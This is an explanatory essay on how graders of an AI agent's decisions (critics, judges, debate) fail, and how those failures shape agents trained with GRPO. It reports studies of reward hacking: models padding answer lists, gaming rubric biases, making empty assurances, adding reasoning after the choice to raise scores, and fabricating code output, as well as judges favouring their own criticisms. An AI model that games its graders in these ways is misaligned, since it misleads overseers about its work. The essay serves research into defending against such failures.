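Graders can also have different jobs. One model, the critic, reads the record and names an option the agent should have considered. A second model, the judge, decides whether that option was open to the agent and better than the one it chose. The judge can help catch missed options it would not have found alone. In a debate, a third model argues against the option before the judge decides.

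Suppose the critic proposes the joint contract with another buyer, and its opponent replies that the other buyer had already signed with someone else, citing an email. The judge can now read one email instead of investigating the whole market. But this depends on the critic thinking of the joint contract, because the judge won't look for an option that neither side mentions.

The critic still has the hard job, so choosing a different model for it can matter. In one of Song's comparisons, a model reviewed its own work. Song then told the same model that it might have missed something and should concentrate on the parts it hadn't mentioned. Together, the two passes found 53 of the 150 errors. The first pass combined with a separate review by GPT-5.4 found 77, though GPT-5.4 may also be a better reviewer.

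Critics also need to work before they see other graders' conclusions. Song describes an earlier pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director, in which the later models could read the earlier ones' conclusions and simply confirmed them. A critic that reads two favourable verdicts on the supply agent may likewise decide that nothing is missing.

The judge should probably differ from the critic too. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In an extreme case reported by Parsa and Rezaei, Sol selected criticisms from a mixed pool that didn't show which model wrote each one, and chose 319 of its own and one by another model. Sol's criticisms may have been better, but the result is too lopsided for a developer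 to let Sol judge its own proposals without another check.

A critic can also make an unworkable option sound convincing. It might propose extending the company's contract for six months at last year's price, and detail the savings, even though the supplier withdrew that price in the spring. A judge that reads only the critic's case would find the plan specific and sensible. The risk is greater when the critic makes many proposals and keeps the one the judge rates highest, since that rating may come from the judge's mistakes.

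A reviewer's severity label can be weak evidence that a finding is correct. In Song's study, reviewers from other companies labeled as major or critical 70% of their correct findings and 55% of the findings that matched no planted error. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real faults that existed before the errors were planted. In other cases, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist, apparently because its knowledge was incomplete. A critic might reject a real contract option for the same reason, or recommend one that no longer exists.

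A critic helps only if it can find the flaw. If the critic and the agent both wrongly assume that last year's price still applies, their debate over the size of the saving may make the judge more confident in that assumption. The developer can require the critic to cite a document that the agent could have opened, and have the judge read it too. For a claim that no document settles, such as whether the supplier would have agreed, the judge should give a probability instead of treating the better argument as proof.

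The developer can test the judge beforehand by mixing in options whose status is known, including workable ones that sound odd and unworkable ones with a persuasive case behind them. Chen and colleagues tried a related check on tests that models had written for computer programs, discarding every set of tests that rejected a program known to be correct. This cut the share of correct programs wrongly rejected from between 58% and 92% to at most 5%, but left only 5% to 39% of the sets. A judge that fails such a check may need replacing, but passing shows only that it can handle options somebody already knew about.

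## What happens when the score trains the agent

When a developer uses the alternatives score as a training reward, the grader's mistakes shape the agent's later decisions, including ones that nobody grades.

In a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the agent attempts each task several times. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

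Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so only score differences within the group matter. If the grader overrates every attempt at the supply decision by the same amount, the error cancels out, but if it overrates only the attempts that list five or more options, the agent learns to list that many.

### Habits that grading errors teach

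An agent trained by a grader that counts options learns to pad its list, because adding a few absurd alternatives to the favoured one takes only a few words. *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of growth in a medical model trained to answer with ranked lists. One reward depended on how near the top the correct answer appeared, so extra entries at the bottom did not lower the score. Under this reward, the average list grew from 2.4 entries to 17. The share of lists containing the correct answer rose from 40% to 62%, but training with another reward produced 61% with an average of 4.5 entries, so most of the extra entries were unnecessary.

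If a grader can list only a few options, training on its scores teaches the agent to cover those few. Suppose it lists renewing, switching and building in-house. An attempt that also considers the six-month extension earns no more than one that doesn't, so the agent has no incentive to keep looking for extensions. A fixed reference set of options has the same effect, though the list is longer. If "split the order" appears in the reference sets for many supply decisions, the agent may learn to mention it in all of them, even where the contract forbids it.

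Penalties for unfamiliar options are worse because they lead the agent to choose good options less often. If the grader values the extension at 45 instead of 70, the agent's attempts score below the group average when it chooses the extension, so it gradually stops choosing it. The developer then sees fewer of the attempts that could reveal the grader's mistake.

If the grader reads only the agent's written reasoning, training rewards the agent for listing options, whether or not they affected its choice. The agent can decide to switch and then add a paragraph about renewal to raise its score. An agent that considered the extension without writing about it gets no credit. A developer can test whether the listed options affect the choice by making one of them much better and rerunning the decision. An agent that actually compares its options should then choose that one.

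### Training on an incomplete answer key

Chen and colleagues measured how much a flawed list of answers harms training. They gave a small Qwen2.5 model a definition and an example sentence and asked for one word that fit. A larger Qwen2.5 model had written the answer key by listing acceptable words for each of 2,400 questions. The researchers trained two copies of the small model in the same way, except that they rewarded one for words in this key and the other for words in WordNet. They then tested both copies against WordNet on questions kept out of training.

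They repeated the experiment with numbers, asking for a whole number that met a condition, such as lying between 20 and 80 and being divisible by 3 or 5. Software can compute every correct answer, so this reference has no gaps. The test conditions differed from the training conditions. The table shows averages over six runs of each task.

| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference answers in the model-written key | 51% | 93% |
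| Accuracy before training | 56.7% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the model-written key | 72.6% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy after training on the reference | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Loss from using the model-written key | 18.5 points | 1.9 points |

Training on the flawed key still helped in both tasks, but less than training on the reference. The reference gave better results in all six runs of each task, though in one run of the numbers task the margin was only 0.1 points.

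The loss was smaller on numbers partly because the key was much better. It contained most of the correct answers, and nearly 99% of its entries were right. The model also had less to learn, since it started at 89%. Key quality can't be the whole explanation, because four other models lost 23 to 32 points with the same word key.

The word figure is also less certain because WordNet leaves out real synonyms. One copy trained on WordNet, which was also the test reference, while the other trained on a model-written key and lost marks for any good word WordNet lacked. If half of each copy's rejected answers were correct, the gap would shrink from 18.5 points to about 9. Even if none of the WordNet-trained copy's rejected answers were correct, more than two thirds of the other copy's would have to be for the ranking to reverse.

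Wrong entries seem to have done more damage than missing ones. The key lacked about half of the acceptable words, but only 12% of the trained model's correct answers went unrewarded, because it mostly used common words that the key included. WordNet rejected 18% of the model's rewarded answers, compared with 4% for the copy trained on WordNet. Chen and colleagues had predicted that training would make the model stop giving correct words missing from the key and narrow its range of answers. The results confirmed neither prediction, although the training was short. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a short list of options makes an agent forget the others, though that is still reasonable to expect.

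The percentages don't carry over to options. Any acceptable word earned the full reward, so the model could do well without the missing ones. But if a list of options lacks the extension, the agent can earn full marks for switching, worth 55, when it could have had 70. The model also gave only one word at a time, so it couldn't pad its answer. The danger of false entries does carry over, and the loss still won't show up in the training score, because that score comes from the same flawed key.

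### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Other researchers have trained models on full rubrics and compared the rubric score with a separate measure of quality. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to answer medical and science questions, then had three stronger models check the grader's verdicts. Among the criteria that a weak grader newly credited the model with meeting on medical questions, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

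But the strong grader didn't solve the problem. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for things an answer should contain, and a criterion that rewards listing alternatives has the same bias toward adding content.

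*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal in medical consultations. Training raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate doctor-written criteria for getting the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and graded them again. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. A supply agent could gain in the same way by naming a split order without working out its cost.

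An agent may be able to score well without naming any alternatives. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores that graders give to empty assurances when the required content is missing. For a decision, such an assurance could be the agent's claim that it reviewed every reasonable option.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some aspects of quality got worse as the overall rubric score improved, and that models favoured the aspects with the most criteria. Training on a decision rubric with six items about alternatives and one about reasoning could therefore produce agents that list many options but compare them badly.

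Agents don't exploit every flaw in a grader. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted eight known biases in graders to see when models would start exploiting them. Models exploited six, after 68 to 478 training steps, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training.

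### Crediting only options that pass a check

One way to discourage padding is to give credit for an option only if it was available and worth considering. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a similar rule for medical advice. The researchers grouped related criteria, gave credit only when an answer met the whole group, and added faults that cancel the credit, such as delaying urgent care. Naming an item without analysis then raised the reward by 2.2 points instead of 7.3, and recommending a needless test lowered it by 5.8. After training with this rule, the model scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, compared with 26.0 after training with the ordinary rubric, but still far below the 54.1 it had scored before any training.

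For the supply decision, a group could require the agent to name an option, show that it was available and estimate its value. But the agent can still exploit errors in the grader's valuations. Suppose the reward depends on the best option considered, and the valuations have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. If the agent has considered switching, worth 55, and adds ten filler options worth 40 each, the grader has about an even chance of valuing at least one filler above 55. Valuing the winning option a second time would remove most of that gain. This safeguard is supported by arithmetic rather than by the medical experiment, which didn't involve choosing among valued options.

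### Charging for useless entries

A developer can also subtract points for filler. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) tested this on a model that names the emotions in a recording. The model had been listing redundant words because each extra one might match the reference. All three penalties tested stopped the overlong answers, and performance fell only from 68.39 to between 67.60 and 68.05. The strictest penalty made the reward deteriorate during training, so the paper recommends the milder two.

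*A²Search* (2025) used F1 as the reward for questions with several correct answers, so that wrong additions lower the score. Suppose the agent lists $n$ answers, the reference has $m$, and $t$ of the listed ones are correct. Adding an answer with probability $p$ of being correct raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(t+p)}{n+m+1} > \frac{2t}{n+m}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

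When the F1 is 0.6, an extra answer is worth adding only if it has more than a 30% chance of being correct. On four sets of multi-step questions, the larger model averaged an F1 of 48.4%, compared with 44.4% for a version trained to give one answer.

The same penalty can discourage original options, such as the joint contract, if the grader compares them only with the reference list. The developer should therefore penalize an option only after checking that it is useless, and leave the score unchanged when the grader can't determine whether it is.

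### Hiding or changing the reference set

The agent can learn the contents of the reference set from its rewards, so hiding the set isn't enough to keep the agent from exploiting it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model without showing it the rubric, and it still learned to exploit the rubric.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly dropped 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. They scored all attempts at the same question on the same criteria, so the scores remained comparable. On science questions, this slowed the decline in a stronger judge's scores but didn't stop it. By step 600, those scores had fallen 21.5 points from their peak for the model trained on the full rubric, 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria dropped, and 16.4 with 50%.

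Random removal can't help with an option that was never on the list. If no list for the supply decision includes the joint contract, no random part of one will include it either. New entries have to come from somewhere else. *MetaRubric* revises its criteria during training in response to the model's errors. Xia and colleagues infer missing aspects of quality from overall preferences between answers, which generally produced better answers than training on one reward. To expand a list of options, the developer can keep adding good suggestions from the agent's own attempts.

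### Evaluating with a fresh grader

A grader not used in training can show when the training score has stopped measuring the quality of the answers. Yang and colleagues had two judges score the same medical answers every 20 training steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the judge used in training kept rising to 72%. A developer who saw only the training judge's score would have kept training. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much to run, so the researchers didn't use it for every reward.

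A new grader also needs a new basis for its verdicts. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the three checkers preferred the worse answers as long as they used the training rubric. An evaluation of whether an agent considers alternatives should include decisions for which people have independently found good options, because a new model may overlook the same options as the old one.

Evaluation detects the problem but doesn't correct the reward. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, also updated the grader. They trained a model to write programs, using a learned grader's scores as the reward, and measured true performance by running the programs. With a fixed grader, true performance fell by 90% during training. When they kept retraining the grader on real results for 10% of the programs, final true performance was six times as high as with the fixed grader. Retraining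 the grader on another model's verdicts helped less.

Business decisions offer fewer real results to learn from, but a company can still ask suppliers whether they would grant an extension, then use their answers to correct the grader when it is wrong.

### Giving the criterion less weight

If nobody knows how many worthwhile options the grader can find, the developer might lower the weight of the alternatives criterion. This helps less than it seems to. Suppose the reward is $r_i = w g_i + q_i$, where $g_i$ is the alternatives score, $w$ is its weight and $q_i$ is everything else. If all the attempts in a group tie on everything else, then

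$$A_i = \frac{w\,(g_i - \text{mean}(g))}{w\,\text{std}(g)} = \frac{g_i - \text{mean}(g)}{\text{std}(g)}$$

and the weight disappears. In those groups, a weight of 1% rewards padding as strongly as a weight of 50%. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, and there a lower weight does reduce the incentive.

Experiments with other kinds of weighting are not encouraging. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that changing the weights of medical criteria didn't prevent the decline. Yang and colleagues gave more weight to criteria on which the attempts differed, which worked worse than ordinary training. Neither study set weights according to how many options a grader could find, so that version of the idea has only reasoning to support it.

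Giving the alternatives score a weight of zero in training is safer until the developer has tested the grader on known misses. The developer can still record the score and watch how it changes. With a weight of zero, however, training gives the agent no direct reason to look for better options.

### Harm in training and in a single evaluation

In a one-off evaluation, the damage from a biased score depends mainly on how often the grader is wrong and whom the errors favour. In training, it depends more on whether the agent can learn to cause the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed this by planting errors in an otherwise perfect arithmetic checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model switched formats and learned almost as much, but took longer. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing a particular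 word, the model learned to use that word.

The harm depended on the word. Gupta and Joshi reported final accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model mostly put "Certainly" in front of ordinary arithmetic, but with "python" it began writing code and making up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes. If one supply record in a hundred earns undeserved credit for a stock phrase, that barely affects a single evaluation, but training can put the phrase in nearly every record.

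Random errors can matter less in training than in judging a single decision, because training can average them over thousands of attempts. A grader that is wrong 40% of the time would be nearly useless for judging one of an agent's decisions. But in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, and the model still scored 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Another model in the same research collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

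Using the score to choose among many attempts can also cause harm like that of training on it. Reddy M and Karmakar had a learned grader pick the best of up to 2,048 short programs, without training anything. The true quality of its pick peaked at about 512 candidates, then fell to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Picking by running the programs reached 0.83. A developer who generates hundreds of supply plans and keeps the one with the best alternatives score is likewise selecting for plans the grader overrates.

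Mistakes in an evaluation are easier to undo than mistakes in training. A developer who later learns that the grader overlooked extensions can regrade the stored records. An agent trained on the old scores would need retraining, and may already have signed contracts.
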